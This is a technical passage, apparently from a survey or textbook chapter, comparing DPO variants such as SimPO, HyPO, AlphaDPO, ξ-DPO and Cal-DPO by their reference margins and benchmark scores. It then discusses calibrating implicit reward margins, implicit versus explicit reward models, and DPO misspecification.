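SimPO also did better on Arena-Hard in all four settings. The SimPO paper argues for dropping the reference model because it isn't used to generate text. After DPO training on UltraFeedback, almost half of the training pairs whose implicit reward margin had the correct sign still had a lower average log-likelihood for the chosen response than for the rejected one. SimPO trains directly on that average. It also ran about 20% faster and used about 10% less memory than a standard DPO implementation, though computing the reference log-likelihoods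 in advance would remove much of this advantage.

In a more controlled comparison, Liu and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion. They kept the DPO loss and changed only the reward. One run used the plain log-likelihood β · log πθ(y | x), with no length normalisation or target margin (γ = 0). Another used a reference model that scores each response without seeing the prompt. Both runs and standard DPO started from the same Mistral-7B checkpoint, and each used its own best β.

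| Reward | Best β | AlpacaEval 2 | Ranking accuracy | Average output length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 7.57 | 43.5% | 205 |
| DPO | 0.01 | 16.25 | 60.5% | 359 |
| Plain log-likelihood, no reference | 100 | 12.84 | 69.7% | 745 |
| Reference that does not see the prompt | 0.01 | 13.63 | 60.2% | 389 |

Without a reference model, the policy ranked more pairs correctly but wrote worse answers that were twice as long. Including a model that ignores the prompt (last row) kept the answers almost as short as DPO's. Such a model's likelihoods don't reflect whether a response answers the question, but longer text still gets a lower total likelihood. Much of the reference model's effect on output length therefore seems to come from a rough correction for length. The score rose by less than a point, however, so DPO's reference must also contribute something that depends on the prompt.

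Meng and colleagues' tests support this explanation. When they removed length normalisation from SimPO, its score on Mistral-7B Base fell from 21.5 to 11.9, 3.2 points below DPO. In Liu and colleagues' comparison, the plain log-likelihood scored 3.4 points below DPO. Meng and colleagues also found that the rank correlation between a response's length and its average log-likelihood was 0.82 for SimPO without length normalisation, 0.59 for DPO and 0.34 for full SimPO. Both teams therefore found that removing the reference model without normalising for length makes training worse. SimPO does better because it replaces the reference model's rough length correction with an explicit one.

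The target margin also contributes. With length normalisation but t = 0, SimPO scored 16.8 on Mistral-7B Base, only 1.7 points above DPO. The same version scored 30.9 on Mistral-7B Instruct, 4.1 points above DPO. Normalisation and the target margin together thus account for most of SimPO's lead on Base, while normalisation alone accounts for most of it on Instruct.

Tuning β can change the result by a similar amount, as it did in the earlier comparison of DPO with ORPO. In Liu and colleagues' comparison of rewards, the plain log-likelihood worked best at β = 100, ten thousand times DPO's best value. Comparing the two rewards at the same β would mostly have measured how badly that value suited one of them. At β = 100, the gradient weight is 0.993 when the policy margin is −0.05 nats and 0.007 when it is +0.05, so training acts almost entirely on pairs that the policy ranks wrongly.

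Scores differ even more between research groups. For DPO on Mistral-7B Instruct, Meng and colleagues report 26.8, Wu and colleagues 20.3, and Yuan and colleagues 35.1. On Mistral-7B Base, Yuan and colleagues' DPO score of 22.6 is higher than Meng and colleagues' SimPO score. Differences in data and text generation may explain part of this variation, but one method's lead over another is informative only when the same group has trained and tuned both.

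Comparisons within single studies still lean towards SimPO, though not consistently. When Yuan and colleagues retrained both methods, SimPO led by 3 to 6 points in their four main settings. Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser (2026), in *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization*, retrained both on HelpSteer3. With a reward model as judge, SimPO's win rate against DPO on an 800-prompt test was 58.9% for Llama-3.1-8B but only 51.2% for Llama-3.2-1B, which is within the margin of error of 50%. On AlpacaEval, with GPT-4.1 as judge, the 8B DPO model scored slightly higher than the SimPO model, at 16.4 against 15.3. The two methods also nearly tied in the tests in *LSC-DPO*.

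### Clipping at zero

Yuan and colleagues keep the reference margin when it is positive and replace it with zero when it is negative. Their method, Hybrid-DPO (HyPO), sets

T = max{ 0, Δref }

It addresses premature satisfaction by giving a pessimistic pair the same weight it would have without a reference model, so the weight stays above one half until the policy ranks the pair correctly. The change takes one line of code, and training time in the paper's test was within about 1% of DPO's.

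HyPO clips the reference margin to 0 for a majority label but leaves it at +15 for a dissenting label. With T₁ = 0 and T₂ = 15, the balance equation gives a target of +8.3. The usual target formula with T = 0 would give +11, because it assumes that clipping treats both kinds of label alike. If raters are evenly split, the target is −7.5, half of Δref, so clipping reduces the influence of a negative reference margin without removing it.

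The share of raters needed for a correct ranking falls sharply:

| Reference margin | Share needed under DPO, β = 0.1 | Share needed under HyPO, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| −15 | 82% | 62% |
| −50 | 99.3% | 66.5% |

Under HyPO, a two-thirds majority is always enough, however negative the reference margin is. But the implicit reward no longer matches how often the raters agree. At the target of +8.3, the policy has moved 23.3 nats from the reference, which corresponds to 91% agreement instead of the actual 75%.

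#### The headline scores and the ablation

Yuan and colleagues report an average relative improvement of 41.2% over DPO. That figure combines clipping with two other changes. They used a reference model that had already gone through SimPO training, and they added a constant h = 10 to T, so the policy has to clear the clipped margin by another 10 nats. Their ablation on Llama-3-8B separates these changes:

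| Version | Base, AlpacaEval 2 | Instruct, AlpacaEval 2 | Change in the average of four scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full HyPO | 34.7 | 49.5 | – |
| Without the constant | 33.2 | 47.4 | −1.5 |
| Without the SimPO-trained reference | 29.3 | 45.3 | −4.1 |
| Ordinary DPO | 24.3 | 40.9 | −8.9 |

The average covers raw and length-adjusted scores for both models. Removing both the constant and the SimPO-trained reference lowered the average by 4.2 points, so clipping alone accounts for about 4.7 of the 8.9 points between DPO and full HyPO. SimPO scored 30.7 and 46.0 on the same two models, slightly more than HyPO without the SimPO-trained reference. HyPO's lead over SimPO therefore depends on a reference model trained in a separate SimPO run.

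The cleanest evidence for the clip comes from the matched run, which trained DPO and HyPO from the same checkpoint with the same data and hyperparameters. Ranking accuracy was 55.9% with DPO and 60.4% with HyPO, and HyPO's answers won 55.9% of direct comparisons with DPO's on AlpacaEval 2. The hyperparameters came from the Zephyr recipe, so the run does not show how much of the gain DPO would have achieved with a smaller β.

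Some of HyPO's improvement may come from longer answers. On Mistral-7B Instruct, its raw win rate was 16.5 points above DPO's, but its length-adjusted score was only 3.8 points higher. The margin is often negative only because the chosen response is longer. Replacing it with zero pushes the policy to make the longer response more likely in total. Meng and colleagues found the same pressure harmful in SimPO without length normalisation. Yuan and colleagues left normalisation out because they considered it too sensitive to hyperparameters.

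The HyPO paper also acknowledges that the method assumes reliable labels. When a label is wrong and the reference model correctly favors the response marked as rejected, DPO's weight on that pair would fade. Clipping removes this protection, so HyPO may amplify the error.

### Adapting the margin to each pair

Wu and colleagues start from SimPO and object to its use of the same target margin for every pair. AlphaDPO sets the margin to

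t + α · M*

where M* is the pair's implicit reward margin β(Δθ − Δref), standardised to have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one. At α = 0 the method is SimPO. If t = 1 and α = 0.2, a pair whose implicit reward margin is one standard deviation above average has a hurdle of 1.2, and one that is one below has a hurdle of 0.8. Gradients do not pass through the hurdle. When Wu and colleagues let them through, the score of one Llama-3 model fell from 58.7 to 2.7.

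The method brings back the reference model with the opposite sign. In DPO a higher Δref raises the margin that the policy has to clear. In AlphaDPO it lowers M* and therefore the hurdle. A simplified version without standardisation, length normalisation or the constant t has a target of

[ log(p/(1−p))/β − αΔref ] / (1 − α)

At α = 0.1, this is +13.9 for a pair with Δref = −15 and +10.5 for one with Δref = +15, so the policy ends up with a larger margin where the reference model was wrong. At α = 1, the policy margin cancels inside the logistic function, so the gradient weight does not shrink as the policy learns. This setting therefore does not correspond to DPO, although Wu and colleagues suggest that it does.

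Wu and colleagues' ablations suggest that the reference model plays a small part. Making the margin depend on the policy alone raised the score on Llama-3 from SimPO's 55.6 to 57.2, compared with 58.7 for the full method. The corresponding scores on Mistral were 30.2, 31.6 and 32.3. Adding the reference model with the same sign as in DPO gave 56.3 on Llama-3 but lowered Mistral to 28.6. The full method also requires an additional forward pass or stored log-likelihoods, and another hyperparameter, α. Raising α kept improving AlpacaEval 2 scores, while style-adjusted Arena-Hard scores rose and then fell, so the best setting differs between the two benchmarks.

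#### A margin relative to the policy's likelihoods

Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ξ-DPO*, want to avoid tuning β and t together. They drop the reference model and use a ratio. With a⁺ and a⁻ as the policy's average log-likelihoods per token for the two responses, the ratio is

R = (a⁺ − a⁻) / |a⁺ + a⁻|

The ratio R always lies between −1 and 1, and β cancels out of it. The loss is the squared distance from R to a target ξ, with a much weaker penalty once R exceeds ξ. For example, if a⁺ = −0.4 and a⁻ = −0.6, R is 0.2. To reach ξ = 0.35 with a⁺ unchanged, a⁻ would have to fall to −0.83. The required gap in nats therefore varies by pair, and is larger when the policy assigns both responses low probability, although ξ is the same for the whole dataset.

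Fan and colleagues choose ξ from the distribution of R before training. They use the 95th percentile for pairs labelled by a strong reward model, because the two responses in those pairs tend to be close in quality, and the 99.9th for pairs labelled by a weaker one. The values range from 0.28 to 0.9. At ξ = 0.9 the rejected response's average log-likelihood would have to be 19 times as negative as the chosen one's, so in practice training on that dataset moves toward the target without reaching it. As with IPO, disagreement among raters shrinks the target, and a 75% majority halves it.

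Their case against SimPO's target margin t rests partly on a confounded experiment. Lowering t from 6 to 1 raised the win rate from 3.2% to 49.5% on pairs with small quality gaps but hardly changed it on pairs with large gaps. However, they used β = 2 for the small gaps and β = 10 for the large ones. The hurdle per token is t/β, so it fell from 3 nats to 0.5 for the small gaps but only from 0.6 to 0.1 for the large ones. The difference in sensitivity may therefore come from β rather than the data.

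Wu and colleagues and Fan and colleagues trained the same models on the same datasets. The table gives length-adjusted AlpacaEval 2 scores.

| Model | DPO | SimPO | AlphaDPO | ξ-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B Instruct | 40.2 | 43.8 | 46.6 | 47.1 |
| Llama-3-8B Instruct, stronger reward model for labels | 51.9 | 55.6 | 58.7 | 57.5 |
| Mistral-7B Instruct | 20.3 | 30.2 | 32.3 | 33.2 |
| Gemma-2-9B Instruct | 70.4 | 72.4 | 73.4 | 75.4 |

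The baseline scores in the two papers are identical to the decimal, so Fan and colleagues apparently reused them instead of repeating the runs. Most of the gaps between AlphaDPO and ξ-DPO are about a point, too small to rank the methods. Labelling the data with a better reward model raised DPO's score on Llama-3 by 11.7 points, more than any change to the loss did on that model.

### Margins from outside information

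The remedies so far use only the two models' likelihoods and the labels. Another approach sets the margin from rewards or from how strongly raters preferred one response over the other.

#### Calibrating to a reward

Xiao, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Cal-DPO*, object that DPO controls only the difference between two implicit rewards, so both can fall. They leave Δref in the loss and add a squared penalty for each response:

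( log [ πθ(y | x) / πref(y | x) ] − r(x, y)/β )²

If the rewards are known to be 2.0 and 0.9, then at β = 0.1 the log-ratios should be 20 and 9 nats, a relative margin of 11 nats. When only preference labels are available, Xiao and colleagues set the rewards to ½ for the chosen response and −½ for the rejected one. The penalties then pull the log-ratios towards +1/(2β) and −1/(2β), or +5 and −5 nats at β = 0.1.

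With unanimous labels, the target is therefore about Δref + 1/β, which is −5 on the example pair. With a 75% majority, it is about −10, compared with −4 for DPO at the same β. Cal-DPO thus does not correct a wrong reference margin, and the full error passes into the policy. It does address likelihood displacement, because the penalty on the chosen response discourages its likelihood from falling. In Xiao and colleagues' runs, the chosen response's implicit reward fell below zero under DPO but kept rising under Cal-DPO.

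Calibrating to actual rewards also makes their absolute level matter. In the earlier example with three responses, each of the optimal policy's log-ratios was lower than the reward by log Z(x) = 0.88. Training the log-ratios to equal the rewards would pull the policy away from the optimum unless each prompt's rewards were first shifted to make Z(x) equal to 1.

The clearest gains were in mathematics. Training a Zephyr 7B model on UltraFeedback with DPO lowered its score on GSM8K, a test of grade-school math problems, from 28.1 to 21.8, while training with Cal-DPO raised it to 34.9. SLiC and CPO, which do not calibrate rewards, raised it to 33.7 and 33.1, so calibration is not needed for much of the gain over DPO. On dialogue, GPT-4 preferred Cal-DPO's answers to the dataset's chosen ones 64.6% of the time, against 59.4% for DPO's.

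#### Preference strength and uncertainty

Some datasets, including HelpSteer3, record how strongly each rater preferred the chosen response. Khorasani and colleagues turn this strength into a margin s, and learn a scale q for each prompt that should be larger when comparisons are noisier. They test two ways of combining them inside the logistic function:

advantage-only: β(Δθ − Δref)/q − s

whole-residual: ( β(Δθ − Δref) − s ) / q

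If s = 0.5, β = 0.1 and q = 1, the hurdle is 5 nats above Δref in both versions. At q = 2, the advantage-only hurdle rises to 10 nats above Δref. The whole-residual hurdle stays at 5, but the loss changes more gradually around it. For a 75% majority with the same strength on every label, the whole-residual target on the example pair is −1 at q = 1 and +9.7 at q = 2. The target rises because a given majority implies a larger difference in quality when the raters are noisier, so the policy moves further.

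Both formulas keep the whole reference margin. A third version, ULNM-DPO-WR, changes it by dividing each response's log-ratio by the response's length before applying the whole-residual formula. The margin is then a difference in average log-likelihoods, which removes the direct effect of length.

Most prompts have only one labelled pair, which is too little to estimate a scale for each prompt. Khorasani and colleagues therefore split the prompts into five groups and train five pilot policies, each on four of the groups. They score each pair with the pilot that did not train on its prompt, then fit one small network that predicts q from features of the prompt. The network keeps q between 0.5 and 2. They warn that q may reflect the pilots' errors as well as disagreement among raters.

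On the 800-prompt HelpSteer3 test with Llama-3.1-8B, the win rates against DPO were:

| | Scale fixed at 1 | Learned scale |
|---|---|---|
| Whole-residual, summed log-ratios | 54.8% | 55.8% |
| Whole-residual, length-normalised log-ratios | 56.6% | 65.3% |

The learned scale added about 9 points with length normalisation but only 1 without it. Khorasani and colleagues offer a partial explanation by proving that, with summed log-ratios, varying response lengths can make the fitted scales differ between prompts even when the pairs are otherwise equivalent. On AlpacaEval, the length-normalised version scored 21.6 with the learned scale and 17.8 without it, compared with 16.4 for DPO.

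The result is promising but preliminary, because the researchers trained each method with only one seed and did not fully retune the baselines. They selected the winning version on a separate set of 400 prompts, so the 800-prompt test is a fair check on that choice. The method also benefited from five pilot runs that DPO did not need. Comparing it with five differently tuned DPO runs would show whether the extra computation is worthwhile.

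### Matching the remedy to the fault

The remedies differ most in how they treat positive margins and pairs on which raters split evenly. The table gives targets at β = 0.1, without length normalisation, and omits ξ-DPO because its target is a ratio.

| Remedy | Δref = −15, 75% majority | Δref = +15, 75% majority | Δref = −15, even split |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | −4 | +26 | −15 |
| Scaling, γ = 0.5 | +3.5 | +18.5 | −7.5 |
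| Clipping at zero | +8.3 | +23.3 | −7.5 |
| No reference | +11 | +11 | 0 |
| Constant of 10 nats, no reference | +17.8 | +17.8 | 0 |
| Simplified AlphaDPO, α = 0.1 | +13.9 | +10.5 | +1.7 |
| Cal-DPO | −10.2 | +19.8 | −15 |
| Strength margin of 5 nats | −1 | +29 | −15 |

If the audit shows that the margins mostly follow differences in length, the developer should normalise by length. SimPO does this without a reference model, while Khorasani and colleagues' third version keeps the reference model. Clipping is a poor choice here because it pushes the policy towards longer answers and does not change the positive margins that come from short chosen responses.

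When the reference model ranks pairs well but its margins are too large, the most direct correction is to scale them down. A γ below 1 shrinks both positive and negative margins without changing how far a given majority moves the policy. The developer should choose γ based on the quality of generated answers.

Clipping is appropriate when the reference model makes real mistakes and the dataset's labels are reliable. It also makes any label errors more damaging, so practitioners should first read a sample of the pessimistic pairs. If many labels are wrong, it is safer to keep Δref and correct the labels.

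Dropping the reference model makes most sense when its margins carry little information even after length normalisation, as on HH-RLHF, where its average log-probability per token ranked pairs barely better than chance. Training then needs length normalisation, a tuned β and a low learning rate to partly replace the reference model. A developer who already uses SimPO and finds a single target margin too crude or too hard to tune could try AlphaDPO or ξ-DPO.

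Strength margins help when raters recorded how much better the chosen response was, and Cal-DPO helps when the chosen responses lose likelihood during training. Neither corrects Δref. A developer who also has many pessimistic pairs would need a smaller β, or could clip or scale the reference margin before adding the strength margin. Cal-DPO is harder to combine with clipping because its penalties tie each response separately to the reference model, so changing Δref only in the preference term would leave most of the reference model's influence in place.

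## Testing whether the learned margin is accurate

DPO trains the implicit reward margin to match the raters' log-odds, so a margin of z predicts that a share σ(z) of raters will prefer the first response. We can test this prediction by checking whether the model is calibrated on held-out preferences. *RewardUQ* (2026) defines a reward model as calibrated if, for every p, raters prefer the first response in a share p of the pairs to which the model assigns probability p.

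### The calibration test

The test needs pairs that the policy did not train on, preferably with several raters each. For each pair, the developer orders the two responses independently of the labels, computes β(Δθ − Δref) for the first response over the second, and converts it to a probability with σ. The developer then sorts the pairs into ten bins by predicted probability and compares each bin's average prediction with the share of raters who preferred the first response. The average gap, weighted by the number of pairs in each bin, is the expected calibration error (ECE).

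If the preferred response always comes first in the pair, the observed share is 100% in every bin and any model looks underconfident. Luo and colleagues avoid this by fixing the order in advance, for example by hashing the text. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) prints short code for the test, but its first function takes the chosen reward first and the rejected reward second, so a developer has to reorder the pairs before using it. The code also omits any prediction of exactly 1, because the top bin excludes its upper edge. In 32-bit arithmetic, σ(z) rounds to 1 once z passes about 17, so an overfitted policy's most confident pairs would be left out of the results.

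One label per pair is enough to estimate a bin's average. Labels from several raters per pair can also show whether a bin that averages 75% contains pairs that each split 75 to 25, or a mixture of evenly split and unanimous pairs. Few datasets have several raters per pair, so *Judging with Confidence* (2025) used Gemini 2.5 Flash to generate the labels, including ten for each of 5,000 prompts. These show how much one model's labels vary, which may differ from how much people disagree.

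Small bins also inflate the measured error. If the true share is 75%, the share in a bin of 50 single labels will be off by about 5 points on average, even when the model is perfect. With 1,000 labels, it will be off by about 1 point.

A low ECE does not show that the model has learned anything. Before training, the implicit reward predicts 50% for every pair, which is perfectly calibrated if the order of the responses is random. Reward accuracy or the held-out loss shows whether the model has learned. The test also doesn't measure the reference margin, since policies trained against very different references can have identical implicit rewards.

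### Rescaling an overconfident margin

Suppose the pairs with an average margin of 3 form one bin. The model predicts that 95% of raters agree with it, but only 75% do. The log-odds of 75% are 1.1, so the margin should have been 1.1, and multiplying it by 1.1/3 ≈ 0.37 corrects it. In practice one chooses the factor that gives the lowest loss over all the held-out pairs, then checks it on pairs that played no part in the choice. In this invented example, a single factor works for all three bins:

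| Average margin | Predicted share | Observed share | Prediction after multiplying by 0.37 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 62% | 55% | 55% |
| 1.5 | 82% | 64% | 64% |
| 3 | 95% | 75% | 75% |

With equal numbers of pairs in each bin, the ECE falls from 0.15 to less than 0.01.

Multiplying the margin by 0.37 doesn't change the policy, which still gives every response the same probability. At β = 0.1, a margin of 3 means that the policy has moved 30 nats from the reference, although DPO's target for a 75% majority is only 11. The rescaled margin is what the same policy would have if β were 0.037, the value at which 30 nats would be the right distance. Bringing the policy back to 11 nats would take a new training run, perhaps a shorter one or one with label smoothing.

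Rescaling is therefore useful only when a method uses the margin's value. The methods for noisy labels in an earlier section use it to judge whether a label is wrong. Without rescaling, a margin of 3 implies that one rater in 20 would choose the label that contradicts it, but in this example one in four would.

The right factor differs between runs because the size of the implicit reward margin depends on β, as Kruzhilov's sweep showed. A single factor can also hide errors that cancel. If the margin is too large when the first response is longer and too small when it is shorter, the bins may look right on average. Repeating the test separately by length difference and by the sign of Δref would reveal such errors.

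### The implicit reward as a reward model

An explicit reward model is a language model with an added output layer that scores each response. It can start from the same checkpoint as a DPO policy and train on the same pairs with the same logistic loss, so comparing the two shows what DPO loses or gains by expressing the reward through likelihoods.

Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024), in *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, compared explicit reward models with DPO's implicit reward on TL;DR summaries. They trained Pythia models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters with four random seeds, using the same learning rate, batch size and data order for both methods. The explicit reward models ranked 62.8%, 66.9% and 68.9% of validation pairs correctly, respectively. DPO's implicit reward, with β = 0.05, was less accurate at every size.

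The researchers suspect three causes. The explicit reward model's loss acts only on the score at the final token, whereas DPO's acts on every token. DPO also has the coefficient β. Finally, the explicit model can change a score greatly by adjusting its output layer, while DPO must shift the log-probabilities of many tokens. The researchers did not test these explanations separately, and a learning rate that suits one method may not suit the other.

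The explicit models were not well calibrated either. Their accuracy rose with the size of the score difference, but did not follow the curve given by σ. Accuracy also varied between batches of labels, from 50.8% to 77.1% for the smallest model, so calibrating on a single batch could give misleading results.

Raters in the validation split also recorded their confidence from 1 to 9. The largest explicit model was 79.5% accurate on pairs marked 1, about 58–59% on those marked 4 or 6, and 76.5% on those marked 9. Huang and colleagues were puzzled by the high accuracy at the low end of the scale, which they took to mean low confidence. But the results contain no 5 and are nearly symmetrical around it, so the scale probably runs from a strong preference for one summary to a strong preference for the other. If so, accuracy rises with the strength of the preference, and a developer with only one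 rater per pair can check whether the implicit margins do too.

#### Unfamiliar data

Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, tuned the implicit and explicit reward models separately. They trained Gemma 2B, Gemma 7B and Mistral 7B on one of three preference datasets, then evaluated each model on held-out pairs from that dataset and on five other datasets. The explicit model won 52% of its comparisons with the implicit one on the held-out pairs and more than 90% on the other datasets. The implicit reward's accuracy was lower by 3% on average and by 7% at most.

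This may explain part of the gap on TL;DR. The training split compares summaries from 47 pairings of models and the validation split covers 241, which means that much of the validation data was also unlike the training data.

The explicit reward model also led to higher-scoring generated answers. Lin and colleagues trained Gemma 2B with iterative DPO, labelling the new responses with either an explicit or an implicit reward model. After two rounds, the model's length-adjusted AlpacaEval score was 13.86 with the explicit reward model and 11.13 with the implicit one. Ordinary DPO had given a score of 10.09, so labelling with the implicit reward added only about one point.

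#### Sensitivity to wording

Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, attribute the weakness of implicit reward models to their reliance on the wording of responses. In their clearest experiment, the prompts asked whether a model agrees with a statement. They wrote four chosen responses that agree and four rejected ones that disagree, then trained explicit and implicit reward models on four small language models. Both kinds ranked the original responses perfectly. On paraphrases, the explicit models were still perfect, but the implicit ones were right only about 2% of the time. This is far below the 50% expected by chance, so training had pushed the implicit models to rank the paraphrases in the wrong order.

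A policy's next-token probabilities must sum to one. If "Yes" and "Sure" are both likely openings, raising the probability of "Yes" takes probability away from "Sure", so an agreeing answer that starts with "Sure" can lose reward. An explicit reward model scores the network's internal representation of the whole response. Sentences with similar meanings tend to have similar representations, so their scores tend to rise together.

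The effect was milder on real data. Among six models of 1 to 8 billion parameters trained on UltraFeedback, the explicit versions did better on test responses that GPT-4.1 had paraphrased or translated, but the implicit versions did as well or better on mathematics and code. Unfamiliar subject matter is therefore not always a problem for the implicit reward, and a calibration set should include reworded answers as well as new topics.

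Razin and colleagues also show that a policy can learn to recognise good answers without learning to write them, so they reject the popular explanation that an implicit reward is harder to learn because it requires both. They trained Pythia-1B to tell whether a path visits every point of a graph once and returns to its start. The implicit reward was 99.3% accurate on new graphs, against 98.0% for the explicit one, yet the policy never produced a correct path. They prove that the policy can recognise correct answers with a margin of δ while raising their total probability by a factor of at most exp(δ/β). For δ = 1.1 and β = 0.1, that factor is about 60,000. If the reference gave the correct answers a combined probability of 10⁻²⁰, the policy could recognise them reliably and still almost never write one.

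Later results still favour explicit reward models. On *RMGAP* (2026), a benchmark of varied preferences, the implicit reward of Tülu 3 8B DPO ranked 55.4% of pairs correctly, while three explicit models scored between 61.9% and 70.0%. These models differ in their training data, so the gap is weaker evidence about the method than the matched experiments are. All of these scores depend only on the sign of the margin, so an implicit reward that ranks most pairs correctly could still be badly overconfident.

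### Confidence in the policy's own answers

Calibration for language models can also concern factual answers rather than preferences. In *The Alignment Paradox*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) report calibration errors for models before and after preference training. They asked 22,267 factual questions and measured a model's confidence as the geometric mean of the token probabilities in its answer. Their ECE is the gap between this confidence and the share of answers that were correct.

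Across five model families, the instruction-tuned versions had a much higher ECE than the base models. For Llama 3.1 8B, it rose from 0.018 to 0.262. In checkpoints from the Tülu 3 project, the number of wrong answers given with at least 95% confidence rose from 63 for the base model to 258 after SFT, 621 after DPO and 852 after reinforcement learning. DPO accounts for a large part of this increase, but not all of it.

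These figures cannot show that the implicit reward margin is miscalibrated, because even a perfectly calibrated margin can make a policy overconfident. Suppose a question has two possible answers, the reference model gives each a probability of 50%, and 75% of raters prefer one of them. At β = 0.1, the correct implicit margin of 1.1 adds 11 nats to the log-odds of the preferred answer, so the optimal policy gives that answer with a probability of 99.998%. If the majority is wrong about the facts, the policy will almost always give the wrong answer. The policy's confidence would match the 75% only at β = 1.

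Long training makes the problem worse. When Huang, Li and colleagues trained Mistral-7B with DPO for ten epochs, the expected calibration error (ECE) rose from 0.282 after the first epoch to 0.410 after the last, and accuracy fell from 47.6% to 42.9%. They propose a ceiling on the implicit reward margin, set at 3.8 or lower depending on how uncertain the reference model is. A pair whose margin exceeds the ceiling contributes no gradient. After eight epochs, the ceiling reduced confident errors from 2,409 to 1,559. After one epoch, it reduced them only from 1,630 to 1,591, so it does little in a run of ordinary length. It also doesn't calibrate preferences, because a margin of 3.8 still corresponds to 98% predicted agreement on a pair where 75% of raters agree.

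### Errors that clean data cannot remove

Suppose the labels are accurate and unlimited, and training finds the exact minimum of the loss. The margin can still be wrong if the policy cannot express the true reward. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* proves that DPO then picks, from the rewards that the policy can express, the one that minimises

Σ n(a, b) · KL( p*(a, b) ‖ p(a, b) )

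Here n(a, b) is the number of comparisons between responses a and b, p* is the true share of raters who prefer a, and p is the share that the implicit reward predicts. DPO projects the true reward onto the set of rewards that the policy can represent. If the true reward is in that set, DPO finds it and the sum is zero. Otherwise, the number of comparisons for each pair determines which pairs DPO gets wrong.

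#### A reversed preference

The paper's three-response example, mentioned earlier, shows how this can reverse a preference. Responses A, B and C have rewards of 2, 3 and 1, or equivalently 1, 2 and 0, and the policy's single parameter θ sets their probabilities:

π(A) = e^θ / Z, π(B) = e^(−θ) / Z, π(C) = 1 / Z, with Z = 1 + e^θ + e^(−θ)

The reference model has θ = 0 and gives each response a probability of one third. With u = βθ, the implicit reward margin is u for A over C, −u for B over C, and 2u for A over B. The true margins for these pairs are 1, 2 and −1, respectively. Ranking A above C requires a positive u, but ranking B above C requires a negative u, so every policy of this form gets at least one preference wrong.

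Setting the derivative of the loss to zero gives the following results. The last column is the policy's average reward at β = 1. This average starts at 1.

| Comparisons in the data | u | Predicted share for A over C (true: 73%) | Predicted share for B over C (true: 88%) | Predicted share for A over B (true: 27%) | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal numbers | −0.43 | 40% | 60% | 30% | 1.17 |
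| A–B 100 times as common as each other pair | −0.50 | 38% | 62% | 27% | 1.20 |
| A–C 100 times as common as each other pair | +0.91 | 71% | 29% | 86% | 0.85 |

When comparisons between A and C dominate the data, DPO fits that pair almost perfectly, which forces u close to 1. The same u sets the margin for A over B to 1.8, so the model predicts that 86% of raters prefer A, when 73% actually prefer B. The probability of B, the best response, falls from 33% to 10%, and the policy ends up worse than the reference model.

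RLHF with the true reward would avoid this. At β = 1 it would set θ to about −1 and reach an average reward of about 1.42, however often each pair appears in the data. The penalised objective averages over the responses that the policy generates, so the comparison counts do not affect it once the reward is known.

A held-out set with the same imbalance would hardly reveal the failure, because about 98% of its comparisons would be between A and C, where the model's prediction of 71% is close to the observed share of 73%. Developers should therefore report calibration separately for different kinds of pair, such as those from different models or tasks, and include kinds that are rare in training.

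The paper's general results approximate the policy near its starting point, and this approximation is accurate when β is large. The example needs no approximation because its margins are exactly proportional to θ. The size of the problem is still unknown in a real language model, which has billions of parameters but shares them across all its responses.

The proposed remedy, AuxDPO, adds an extra variable to the implicit reward of each training response. A penalty steers these variables towards the part of the reward that would not change the policy under RLHF. Before training, Llama 3.1 8B correctly answered 25.4% of the questions in MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning. After training on UltraFeedback, it scored 27.1% with DPO and 39.3% with AuxDPO. The gain is large, but it does not prove that misspecification caused DPO's lower score, because a separate variable for each response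 could also compensate for wrong labels.

#### Preferences that no reward can represent

Even a policy that can express any reward cannot fit preferences that violate the triangle condition. Wills and colleagues measure the violation with the triangle-curl, I, which is the square of the sum that the condition requires to be zero, averaged over random triples of responses. With unrestricted scores, the lowest loss that DPO can reach exceeds the best possible loss by at most I/24. A network of limited size adds a further term that shrinks as the network grows.

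In the earlier example, 75% of raters prefer A to B, B to C and A to C. The log-odds around the loop from A to B to C and back to A sum to 1.1, which is 1.2 when squared. If all three responses are equally common, a random triple contains all three with probability 2/9, so I is about 0.27 and the bound is 0.011. The actual excess, counting random pairs in the same way, is about 0.008.

That excess is small even though the calibration error is visible. The best scores are about 7 points too low on two of the pairs and 7 points too high on the third. No single factor can correct this, because two of the margins need to grow and the third needs to shrink. Reward accuracy is still as high as it can be, because every margin has the right sign.

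A developer with several raters could estimate the triangle-curl directly, but the estimate would be noisy. With ten raters on each of the three pairs, sampling error alone adds about 1.6 to the expected square of the estimate, more than the 1.2 in the example. Wills and colleagues leave a practical estimator to future work.

A set of reward functions can represent preferences that no single reward function can. If three equal groups of raters rank the responses ABC, BCA and CAB, two thirds of raters prefer A to B, two thirds B to C, and two thirds C to A. Three reward functions, one per group, reproduce those shares exactly. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) proves that if each rater's preferences are consistent, some set of k reward functions matches the raters' shares with a mean squared error of at most 1/(4k). For ten functions, that is a root-mean-square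 error of at most about 16 percentage points. Using several functions predicts preferences better, but a developer still has to decide what a single policy should do when the functions disagree.

### Whether to pursue ranking accuracy

A policy can pass the calibration test and still rank many pairs incorrectly, which raises the question of whether to train for correct rankings as well. Chen and colleagues, who studied ranking accuracy, do not recommend it as a measure of quality. They point out that a model could classify the dataset's pairs very well and still write poor text.

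Preference training can improve a model without giving it high ranking accuracy. On AlpacaFarm, Chen and colleagues found that Zephyr 7B DPO, Tulu 2 7B DPO, Gemma 7B IT and Llama 2 7B Chat ranked only 40–42% of pairs correctly. The reference models they tested did about as well, and the exact optimum would do far better. Yet preference training had clearly raised Zephyr's AlpacaEval 2 score. Length explains part of the low accuracy, since all four models ranked 53–54% of pairs correctly when the researchers averaged the log-likelihood per token.

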